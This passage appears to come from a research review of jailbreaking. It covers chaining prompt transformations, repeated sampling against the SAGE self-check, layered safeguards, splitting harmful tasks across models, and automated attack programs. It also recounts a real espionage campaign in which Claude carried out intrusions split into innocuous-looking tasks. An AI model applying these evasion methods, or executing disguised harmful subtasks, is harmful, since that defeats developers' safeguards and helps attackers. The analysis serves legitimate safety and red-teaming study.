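| Average of all except the strongest | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

A pair had to pass two tests. The first, completeness, required both changes to be present in the final text. The classifiers that checked this were right on 91.7% of 266 examples the team had labelled by hand. If their errors are independent, they misjudge at least one of the two changes in about one in six pairs.

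The second test, validity, requires the chain to beat its better member:

$$\text{ASR}(M_2\circ M_1\mid\text{both changes survive})>\max\bigl(\text{ASR}(M_1),\,\text{ASR}(M_2)\bigr).$$

Here ASR is the success rate with one attempt per request, and $M_2\circ M_1$ means applying $M_1$ first and then $M_2$. A success rate based on only a few texts would be unreliable, so the team first dropped every pair of techniques that kept both changes less often than the median pair. For DeepSeek, the median pair kept both changes in 134 of the 520 texts.

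Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the target. The median rule had already removed about half of the pairs, so about a tenth to a quarter of those that reached the second test passed it.

No pair passed on all three targets. One of the paper's tables marks a pair as a gain on every model, but that pair ends with the strongest transformation, and Bugnot and colleagues explain that such chains beat only their weaker member. Of the 11 chains in the table that begin with the same transformation, seven are marked as gains on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only one on GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker who finds a pair that works on one model therefore can't count on it working on another.

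Some of the passes may be luck, because the test has no margin for chance. Suppose two transformations and their chain all have the same true success rate. If a tester measures each transformation on 520 requests and the chain on 134, the chain will score highest about 40% of the time.

A chain that beats its strongest component does not necessarily show that the techniques work better together. On GPT-4 Turbo, the second- and third-strongest transformations succeeded on 13.9% and 9.8% of requests. A chain of the two would beat both with a 14% success rate, but an attacker who tried each in turn could succeed on up to 23.7% if the two worked on different requests.

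### How transformations interfere

In many of the failed pairs, one step undid the other's change. Changes to the characters or format of a text were especially likely to be lost when they came first, because the next step had to read and rewrite the damaged text. When one such transformation came first, most chains didn't keep both changes in any of the 520 texts. Changes to the framing of a request survived much better, and one of them lasted in about 420 texts on average. Timm and colleagues, who tested combined techniques on flagship models from 2026, allowed only one text or media transformation per attempt because models often couldn't parse the result of several.

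Other pairs kept both changes and still failed. In one group, both survived in an average of 338 texts, but only 0.76% of the attempts succeeded. Two of the transformations in this group had succeeded on 24.4% and 17.6% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo when used alone, so chaining them with an ineffective transformation made them much less effective.

Chaining generally weakened the strongest transformation too, so an attacker who had it would usually have done best to use it alone. When it followed a weaker transformation, the chain succeeded more often than the weaker one alone but less often than the strongest alone. Putting it first also generally lowered its success rate.

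In these experiments, Bugnot and colleagues used only two steps, fixed the order in advance and gave the attacker no feedback. An attacker with a judge could discard the chains whose techniques interfere with each other and keep the few that work.

### A rewriting and a self-check

Zhang and colleagues combined a transformation with repeated attempts instead of with another transformation, and tested the combination against a published defence that had resisted each technique on its own.

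In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found that a model can often identify a jailbreak when asked about it but complies when it receives one. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84% of sampled attempts from one attack as harmful but withstood only 8% of them. Their defence, SAGE, uses this ability by adding an instruction that makes the model assess each request before answering. It needs no extra training, and the model produces the assessment and the answer in a single generation. Ding and colleagues tested SAGE on six models against seven attacks, one attack at a time, and report that it stopped an average of 99% of attempts.

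The transformation was a structural rewriting, which changes a request's form but not its meaning. Ding and colleagues had apparently included it among their seven attacks. SAGE had cut the attack's success rate from 96–100% to 0–2% on three small open models.

Zhang and colleagues sent each rewritten request 100 times and compared the results with 100 attempts using the Best-of-N attack's random character changes. Each test covered 100 requests, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers. The rewriting always produces the same text for a given request, so the answers to that text varied only because the target model chooses its words partly at random.

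Without a defence, the two attacks looked similar on two of the three main targets. The random changes broke 89% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B, while the repeated rewriting broke 95% to 97%. With SAGE in place, the results were very different:

| Target | Rewriting, average of single attempts | Random changes, 100 attempts | Rewriting, 100 attempts | Rewriting, 100 attempts, usable detail |
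|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 2% | 22% | 6% |

For the stricter last column, GPT-5-mini graded each successful answer a second time, and a request counted only if at least one answer contained specifics that someone could act on. On Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of the successful answers had the structure of a harmful answer but no substance. The 24% figure is therefore a better guide than 67% to how much real help an attacker would get, and Gemma's 1% is indistinguishable from zero.

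Against SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, the random changes succeeded in 3 of 10,000 attempts, each on a different request, while the rewriting succeeded in 469. The rewriting's coverage rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 28% with ten and 67% with 100.

However, the 67% includes no interaction gain, because running the rewriting alone with the full budget of 100 attempts is the same attack. A tester who did that would have found the weakness without combining techniques. The result is stronger evidence against testing techniques with a single attempt than against testing them separately.

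The size of the effect is also less certain than the table suggests. After fixing an error in their version of the rewriting, Zhang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1-8B test twice and got 61% and 59%. Using a different judge changes the SAGE results by up to ten percentage points, but the repeated rewriting still scores well above the random changes on every target.

### Separating form from variation

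The two attacks differed in two ways, since one changed the form of the request and kept the text fixed, while the other kept the form and varied the text. To find out which difference mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran further combinations on Llama-3.1-8B. They used a language model to reword each request 100 times, and sent the reworded requests both in plain form and after the structural rewriting. They also replaced SAGE with a separate classifier that reads each request and blocks it or passes it on. These are the numbers of requests broken out of 100:

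| Form of the request | Text across attempts | No defence | Self-check (SAGE) | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain | Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Plain | Reworded | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Rewritten | Same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Rewritten | Reworded | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Changing the form of the requests defeated the self-check. With the wording fixed, it raised the number of broken requests from 7 to 67. Varying the wording as well raised the number only to 74, a difference small enough to be chance. The classifier failed because of the varied wording, which raised the number from 13 to 57 when the form was also changed. Once the wording varied, changing the form made little difference (52 broken requests without the change and 57 with it).

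The classifier rarely changed its verdict when the text stayed the same. Of the 100 rewritten requests, it passed 10 every time, blocked 86 every time and gave mixed verdicts on four. With random character changes, 2.6% of attempts got through, compared with 13.2% when the text stayed the same, but at least one attempt got through for 53 requests instead of 14.

The model could still refuse requests that got past the classifier. It gave harmful help on 16 of the 53 requests that got through with random changes, and on 13 of the 14 that got through with the rewriting. Random changes were better at getting past the classifier, but the rewriting was better at overcoming the model's refusal training.

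To help an attack, variation also has to affect something the classifier relies on. Rewording and random character changes each produced about 100 different texts per request. The classifier in the table let at least one attempt through for 86 of the reworded requests and 53 of the randomly changed ones. Another classifier, which first cleaned up the text, did so for 67 of the reworded requests and 93 of the randomly changed ones. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that rewording would do better against both classifiers.

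A combination can therefore succeed when each part exploits a different weakness. Against SAGE, the rewriting puts the request in a form that the model handles badly, and repetition exploits the randomness in its response. In most of the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested, however, both transformations altered the same text to get past the same refusal training, and the second often undid the first. Adding a part helps little when the target doesn't have the weakness that part exploits, as with variation against SAGE or the rewriting against the classifier.

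Even the full combination of rewriting and rewording has no proven interaction gain against either defence. Against the classifier, the combination succeeded on 57 requests, while rewording alone succeeded on 52 and the fixed rewriting alone on 13. Running the two separately could therefore succeed on 52 to 65 requests, depending on how many successes they share, so the interaction gain is between −8 and 5 requests.

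The combination does help when an attacker doesn't know which defence a target uses, which is often the case. It breaks 74 requests against one defence and 57 against the other, whereas the fixed rewriting breaks 67 and only 13.

### Checking and answering in one generation

Submitting the same text repeatedly works against SAGE because the model produces its safety verdict and its answer together. The randomness that varies the answer's wording also varies the verdict, so an attacker can keep trying until the verdict is favourable.

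To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues switched off the target's randomness and repeated the attack with the corrected rewriting. They compared SAGE with two other published defences. In one, the target model checks its own finished answer in a second step. In the other, a separate model checks the request, with its randomness always off. Each entry gives the number of requests broken out of 100, first with the target's randomness on and then with it off:

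| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 | 95 → 81 |
| Check and answer together (SAGE) | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 | 25 → 14 |
| Target checks its finished answer | 88 → 43 | 97 → 77 | 58 → 31 | Not tested |
| Separate model checks the request | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 | 18 → 15 |

The SAGE defence was more sensitive to randomness than the models it protected. Switching off the randomness cut the number of requests for which the attack succeeded by 44% to 100% when SAGE was in place, and by 12% to 24% when the models were undefended.

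Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should screen requests in a separate step with a fixed verdict, but their figures support this only in part. The separate check let fewer requests through than SAGE did on both Llama models, but slightly more on Qwen and Gemma, even with the randomness on. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much a separate check would slow the system down or how many harmless requests it would block. Switching off the randomness also doesn't stop an attacker from varying the text.

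How well SAGE works depends heavily on the model. Qwen and Gemma turned the self-assessment into an explicit refusal in 97% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 33%, and often wrote out the analysis as if that were the task. When Zhang and colleagues made the models end their assessment with a clear verdict, the number of broken requests rose on all four models, by 64 on Qwen. They had expected the change to help.

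The experiment tested one research defence, SAGE, chosen because it had resisted the separate techniques, on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It shows one way a defence can fail, but its percentages aren't estimates for commercial systems with several layers of safeguards.

### Putting the two defences together

The self-check and the classifier have different weaknesses, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using both. The classifier would stop most of the fixed rewritten requests, and the self-check would stop most of the random changes. They haven't tested the two together, and the combined attack succeeded on more than half of the requests against each defence alone.

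We can't predict from those two results how well the defences would work together. At least 31 of the 100 requests must have succeeded against each defence separately, because 74 and 57 add up to 131. But an attacker facing both defences at once needs a single attempt that gets past both, and different attempts may have succeeded against each.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship for two safeguards that see the same attempts. If they let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that gets past both is

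$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10% and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attempts get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. The second safeguard still helps, but much less than a developer who assumed independence would expect.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around two small models from 2023, tuning the attack to each safeguard, and checked whether the same requests succeeded against each one. Some overlap is inevitable because some requests are easier than others. Even with no safeguards, the results of two runs of the same attack on the main target had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards was clearly above that level, so the experiment couldn't show that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond this expected overlap.

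They then attacked the combined safeguards. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded than expected from the separate measurements. Based on those measurements, the full set was also expected to refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

Only one of the seven safeguards, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, stopped most attempts at the first attack, cutting the success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a language model revised its own attempts, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier with a thirtieth of the search budget.

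## Splitting a harmful task among several models

The attacks described so far all have to get a harmful request past the target's safeguards. An attacker can sometimes avoid sending the target a harmful request by splitting the task between two models. The attacker uses the target, a capable model that refuses to do harm, for the difficult but harmless parts, and a weak model that doesn't refuse for the easy but harmful ones. Such weak models are easy to find because anyone can download an open model and remove its refusal training.

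*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of the argument. A user who knows how a forbidden text fits together can request each part in a separate conversation and assemble the parts later. A filter that checks one output at a time won't block any of them. But this only works if the user knows the structure and every part is harmless on its own. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) relaxed both conditions by adding a weak model, which can do the harmful parts and sometimes also plan the split.

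### Why the attacker needs limits

In their formal threat model, the attacker has a set of models $\mathcal M$ and a rule $r$, where $r(o)=1$ if output $o$ is what the attacker wants and $r(o)=0$ otherwise. At turn $n$, the attacker's strategy $a$ uses the record $\tau_{n-1}$ of all earlier prompts and outputs to choose a model $m_n$ and a prompt $x_n$:

$$(m_n,x_n)=a(\mathcal M,\tau_{n-1},r),\qquad o_n=m_n(x_n).$$

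The attacker wins if $r(o_n)=1$ within $N$ turns. If the set contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse of that model.

The definition is useful only if the attacker's own abilities are limited. An attacker who can already write the harmful output could paste it into any model and ask for a copy. Any model that can copy text would then count as open to misuse, and combining models would add nothing.

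Jones and colleagues describe two realistic limits on an attacker. The first is that an attacker who wants to automate the misuse has to settle on one strategy in advance and can't step in to fix each output. The second is that the models may be able to do things no human can. The experiments mostly rely on the first limit.

### A program with a deliberate flaw

The main experiment used models that are long out of date. It had 300 cases, drawn from 100 programming exercises with three possible security flaws each. The attacker wanted a program that worked but contained the chosen flaw. A capable model wrote a secure program without being told about the flaw, and a weak model then edited the program to add it. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw.

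In one control, a single model attempted the whole task in one step. In the other, a single model did both parts, which tests whether the benefit comes from splitting the task or from using two different models.

| Weak model | Alone, one step | Alone, both parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
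| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, whether or not the task was split, because it nearly always refused. Most of the weak models nearly always answered but often couldn't write a working program.

Combining Llama 2 70B with Opus produces a clear interaction gain. The pair makes two model calls per case, and two one-step attempts by Llama 2 70B alone could succeed in at most about 4% of cases, given its average success rate, so the gain is about 39 percentage points. For Mistral 7B, which succeeded in a quarter of cases alone, the same calculation gives a gain of at least 7 points. It doesn't establish a gain for Mixtral, because two attempts by Mixtral alone might have succeeded in 44% of cases, more than the pair did.

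Success rates across all 15 pairs of a weak and a capable model ranged from 1.3% to 49.7%. Llama 2 13B succeeded less often than the smaller 7B version with every capable model, so testers can't reliably use a weak model's size to predict how dangerous it will be when paired with a capable one.

The exact percentages depend on GPT-4's judgement, because even some of the researchers struggled to check the programs without a language model's help. But the team found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with image generators, which it graded by hand. In one of that experiment's three tasks, involving explicit images, the pair succeeded on 30% of prompts, while neither model alone succeeded on more than 2%.

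A person planned the split in both of these experiments, but in another the weak model, Mixtral, did the planning. Mixtral wrote three harmless tasks related to a harmful one, the more capable Opus solved them, and Mixtral used the solutions as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time when it tried them directly, 8.5% when it solved the related tasks itself, and 21.5% when Opus solved them, so better examples helped. However, the combined attack used five model calls, and five direct attempts by Mixtral might have succeeded on as many as 44% of the tasks.

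### When one model does every part

In the programming task, Opus wouldn't do one part because it was openly harmful. If an attacker can make every part look harmless, one capable model may do them all.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested this on AI agents with access to a simulated workplace, including its databases, files and messages. The 253 harmful tasks included stealing data and falsifying records. GPT-4o split each task into six subtasks on average, and the agent received each one in a new conversation. An attack counted as successful only if the agent met every condition for completing the original task.

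Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. After the tasks were split, they completed 43% to 68%. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, since even at 2.8% per attempt, six attempts at a whole task would succeed only 16% of the time. A weak model without refusal training completed none of the whole tasks, so removing refusals from a small model would not have been enough to complete them.

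Some of the subtasks were disguised harmful actions, because Kothamasu and colleagues had GPT-4o separate or conceal the details that would reveal the task's purpose. The disguise worked against filters that check one request at a time. Three safety classifiers each labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless.

A real attack used the same approach in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, with intrusions confirmed at a handful of them. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and assigned them to copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

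Claude carried out the intrusions itself, so this was not a case of a strong model unknowingly helping a weak one. The operators also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and the report can't separate the effect of this deception from that of splitting the task. Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

### Many small questions

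An attacker who wants information can split a forbidden question into smaller ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure how much a capable model adds to what a weak one could do alone. For a set of tasks $T$, they define misuse uplift as

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the capable model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone. A test made of easy questions can't detect uplift, because the weak model already knows the answers.

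They therefore selected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and several capable models without strong safeguards answered identically. In the attack, a small model wrote simpler questions for the target and used the replies to choose an answer. Every attack could make up to 12 calls to the target per question. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

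| Target | Asked directly | Most successful jailbreak tested | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. A developer who makes jailbreaks harder may therefore leave splitting as the easier attack. The scores include some lucky guesses, and choosing the right answer on a test is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

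Splitting lowered accuracy on questions that the target answered when asked directly. The attack therefore succeeded by avoiding refusals, rather than by giving the models more opportunity to reason.

The smaller questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave a harmful prompt a higher risk score than a harmless one. It did so 71% of the time for jailbreaks but only 60% for the smaller questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training the classifier on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 89% and 76%.

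In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one weak model to split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and combine the answers, while varying the model that answered the questions. Within two families of open models, judges often found the final result more useful when a larger model had answered. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8% of the questions but partly refused another 19.2%, and a partial refusal can still contain useful information.

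Liao and colleagues also prove a bound that links this risk to a model's accuracy at predicting text. Let $R_n$ be the chance that a model's combined answers produce something forbidden, and let $R^*$ be the same chance for answers drawn from the ideal distribution that training tries to match. With $k$ questions,

$$|R_n-R^*|\le\sqrt{\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the model's average excess prediction error over a whole answer to question $i$. As the errors shrink, the model's risk must approach $R^*$, which may be high or low.

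The bound is probably of little practical use. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once the errors add up to 2. Five 200-token answers with an excess error of 0.01 per token have a total excess error of 10. The comparisons between models are better evidence that more capable models provide more help, although those models also differ in training and refusals.

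### Training a weak model on harmless answers

An attacker can also use the capable model's answers to train the weak one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on Claude's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight tasks involving chemical weapons. They measured the share of the performance gap that training closed:

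$$\frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}.$$

Here $m$ is the score, $W$ is the weak model before training, $F$ is the weak model after training, and $S$ is the capable model without effective safeguards. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 39% of the gap. Training on textbooks or on the weak model's own answers helped little or made the model worse, so the improvement depended on the capable model.

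In a separate comparison, harmful training data closed 51% of the gap and harmless data closed 34%, so restricting the attacker to harmless answers reduced the benefit by about a third. But harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of the original gap, more than harmful answers from the older model did.

These scores measure real-world danger only indirectly. A language model graded the answers. Its judgments matched those of human experts in 88% of comparisons, but it detected only about half of the mistakes the team had deliberately inserted into other answers.

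Once the weak model is trained, the attacker no longer needs the capable one. Banning the attacker's account at that point would stop further data collection but wouldn't undo the training.

### Whose failure is it?

Jones and colleagues argue that a capable model could enable misuse even if it is perfectly aligned and never produces a harmful output. In their programming experiment, Opus wrote secure code and refused to add a security flaw, as its developer intended. They want developers to test models in combination, and to repeat the tests after release because each new model can be paired with existing ones.

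Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put more responsibility on the capable model's developer. They argue that a safety test should measure what an attacker learns, even if every answer is permissible. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from $p$ to $p'$, they measure the leak as

$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}.$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but only the first gives the attacker an answer they can rely on.

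This measure detects help that an ordinary jailbreak test would miss, but a high score doesn't show who is at fault, since a textbook could also score highly. Calling the help a safeguard failure is more justified when the capable model carries out the harmful actions itself, as in the espionage campaign, than when it writes an ordinary program that someone else later sabotages.

Developers can't easily prevent this by refusing more requests. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a simple defence that randomly withholds answers. If one answer could leak up to $L$ on average and the developer allows a leak of $\epsilon$, the model may answer with probability

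$$t=\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{L},1\right).$$

Suppose $L$ is 1 and the developer allows a total leak of 0.1. The model could then answer one question 10% of the time. If the attacker can ask 20 questions whose leaks add up, the model could answer each only 0.5% of the time. Honest users asking the same questions would get answers just as rarely. For defences that cap the leak, Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit on what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the attacker's. Users with unrelated questions needn't lose much.

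Kaunismaa and colleagues ran into this drawback when they tried a version of Claude guarded by strict classifiers. It refused 99.9% of their first set of harmless chemistry questions. They then found other harmless questions that it would answer, and training on those answers worked about as well as training on an unguarded model's answers, so the classifiers did not prevent the attack.

Developers could instead reserve some scientific help for users they have vetted, or monitor accounts for requests that add up to something harmful. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, find that developers can stop split tasks without blocking many ordinary requests only if they can link requests from the same user. Developers of open models could also test how much their model gains from a more capable one before releasing it. But a stronger model released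 later could make those results out of date after people have already downloaded the open one.

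## How far cheap components can replace a capable attacker

When an attacker splits a task between two models, the capable one supplies ability that the weak one lacks. An attacker without a capable model may depend on one far weaker than the target. Enough searching might make up for the difference, whichever model the attacker uses. Search might instead work only if at least one of its components is capable. Or an attack might need a capable designer, but a cheap model could then run it.

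### The capability gap

The strongest evidence for a limit comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). The team had 22 open models attack 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' refusal training, because a model that refused to write attacks would look weak however capable it was.

The attackers used four published methods, including PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes attempts like those a person might write. Each method allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. For each pairing, the team kept the result of the most successful method.

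Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%, and their success rate rose roughly linearly with their score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell steeply once a target scored higher than the best attacker.

To describe this pattern, the team defined the capability gap between an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$ as

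$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad\text{where}\quad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 89% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 20% to 30%. For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the logit of the success rate $y$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(y)=k\delta+b.$$

The slope $k$ measures how strongly success depends on the gap, and $b$ measures how vulnerable the target is to an equally capable attacker. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

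The target Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 63%, and its fitted line has a slope of 2.05 and an intercept of 2.83. The line predicts that an attacker scoring 60% will succeed on 93% of requests, one scoring 30% on half, and one scoring 15% on 14%. So an attacker's capability does limit its success, but gradually, and an attacker that scores far below this target can still succeed often.

The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B didn't fit the pattern, because they resisted even much more capable attackers. On Llama 2 7B, the fitted line predicts that an equally capable attacker would succeed on less than 2% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training explains this, since Llama 2 models are known to refuse some harmless requests and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A developer's choices can therefore affect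 a model's resistance more than the capability gap between attacker and target does.

The team also used the curve to forecast how well human testers will do against future models. They assumed that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and predicted that human testers will succeed less often as models pass that score. But an exam score is a rough measure of red-teaming skill, and people also apply what they learn from one request to the next.

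The forecast's exact percentages are doubtful too. Its published slope and intercept (1.73 and −0.79) imply that an attacker would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable target, but the separate fits for 23 targets, leaving out the four exceptions, give a median of about 77%. The lines also fit worst on the models most relevant to the forecast. They explain only 29% to 47% of the variation in success on o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 59% to 82% on the open models that follow the trend.

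### One attacker model and 25 attempts

These attacks had several components, but in each pairing a single model both wrote the attempts and judged the answers during the attack. A weak attacker therefore also had a weak judge. The results are for individual attacker models, so they can't show what several different models could do together.

Panfilov and colleagues separated the attacker's role from the judge's in one experiment, running PAIR with two fixed attackers and changing only the judge. A better judge was better at picking the most promising attempt, but the share of requests broken within 25 attempts hardly changed. So a weak judge hardly weakens PAIR if something more reliable checks every answer afterwards. That may not hold for TAP, where the judge decides which attempts to develop further.

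Some weak attackers also failed for reasons that another component might fix. The methods required a set format, and the team counted any attempt that didn't follow it as a failure. The smallest models often wrote incoherent or repetitive text after losing their refusal training.

The limit of 25 attempts matters more. The Best-of-N attack makes its random character changes without a language model, so its generator has no capability to measure, yet with thousands of attempts per request it succeeded on most requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of method also matters. In tests by He and colleagues, success varied widely between methods that used the same small attacker model.

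Panfilov and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. More successful methods let attackers overcome a wider capability gap, and TAP did best overall. A better search can therefore replace some capability, although more capable attackers still did better with every method.

An attacker's success may also depend on a fairly specific capability. Success correlated more closely with attackers' scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than in science and engineering. This is weak evidence about causes, because better models do better in nearly every subject, but the pattern would make sense if these four methods relied on persuasion. A search that makes random changes doesn't rely on persuasion, so the curve may not apply to it.

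### Attacks developed on small models

An attacker can also search for prompts on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. Shelar and Desell's *ToxSearch* evolved prompts that drew abusive language from Llama 3.1 8B. One model changed the prompts, and Google's toxicity classifier scored the answers. Small changes to individual words were the most dependable, while rewriting whole prompts led to more refusals.

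Shelar and Desell's best prompts kept some of their effect on models that had played no part in the search, though the toxicity of the answers fell by about half on most of them. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether related or unrelated models were more vulnerable. It also measures how rude an answer is, which is little evidence of whether the same approach would get help with a weapon.

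Another option is to train a small attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attempts that succeed. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther et al., 2026) describes two obstacles. A well-protected target almost never gives harmful help, so the attacker receives too few rewards to learn from. Training against a weaker target provides plenty of rewards, but the attacker learns tricks that fail on stronger models.

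Panfilov and colleagues also report that attackers trained against one target often do poorly on newer ones. They concede that special training could turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker without raising its MMLU-Pro score, and their curve would not reflect the improvement. The tests by Feng and colleagues showed that training can produce a strong attacker, but attackers may have to repeat the training as targets change.

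### A capable designer and a cheap attacker

Yuan and colleagues instead searched for a better attack program. In their system, AgenticRed, GPT-5 writes programs that direct a cheaper model's attacks. The search works like the fuzzing loop, except that each candidate is a whole attack program. It starts from an archive of two existing methods and their success rates. In each generation, GPT-5 writes three new programs, and the system tests each on 16 requests. It then tests the best one on 50 requests and adds it to the archive.

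GPT-5 only designed the attack programs. The older open model Mixtral-8x7B ran them against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3-8B ran them against a copy of itself. The best programs succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B.

The two Llama results are striking because both models were exceptions to the capability curve. The line that Panfilov and colleagues fitted for Llama 2 7B predicts that Mixtral would succeed on only about 5% of requests. The line fits poorly, the test conditions differed, and AgenticRed's programs can send far more than 25 queries per request. But the gap between 5% and the observed 96% makes it unlikely that Mixtral's own ability set the limit.

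Yuan and colleagues then ran two of the programs on commercial models without adapting them:

| Target | Evolved on Qwen3-8B: requests broken | Queries per success | Evolved on Llama 2 7B: requests broken | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 20 | 100% | 46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70% | 52 | 100% | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 85 | 88% | 221 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 55 | 60% | 957 |
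| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 53 | 48% | 736 |

The program that was evolved on Llama 2 7B succeeded more often but needed more queries. On the two Claude models, its success rate was only four to six percentage points higher than the other program's, and it used 14 to 17 times as many queries per success. An attacker worried about losing an account might well prefer the less successful program. The success rates may be somewhat too high, since human reviewers rejected about 9% of the successes they checked.

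Further tests suggest that the attack depended more on a capable designer than on a capable model to use the programs. When Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, replaced Mixtral, the attack succeeded less often but still beat the earlier methods. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer, the programs improved only slightly on the archive. GPT-5's programs included starting instructions drawn from published research on jailbreaks, which DeepSeek-R1's mostly lacked. The programs therefore let a much weaker model use some of GPT-5's knowledge.

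GPT-5 also needed a good method to start from. When the team removed the better of the two methods from the archive, progress stopped after the second generation. Writing one program per generation instead of three lowered the result by only six percentage points, so variety among the candidates mattered much less than the designer or the archive.

*Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, EvoSynth, which uses the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to design and run its attacks. One agent chooses an approach, another writes a program to carry it out, and a third runs the program and exchanges messages with the target. If the attack fails, a coordinator decides which agent tries again. With up to 180 queries per request, EvoSynth succeeded on an average of 95.9% of requests across seven targets, compared with 85.7% for the best earlier method.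 The widest margin was on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where EvoSynth succeeded on 85.5% of requests and the next best method on 52.5%.

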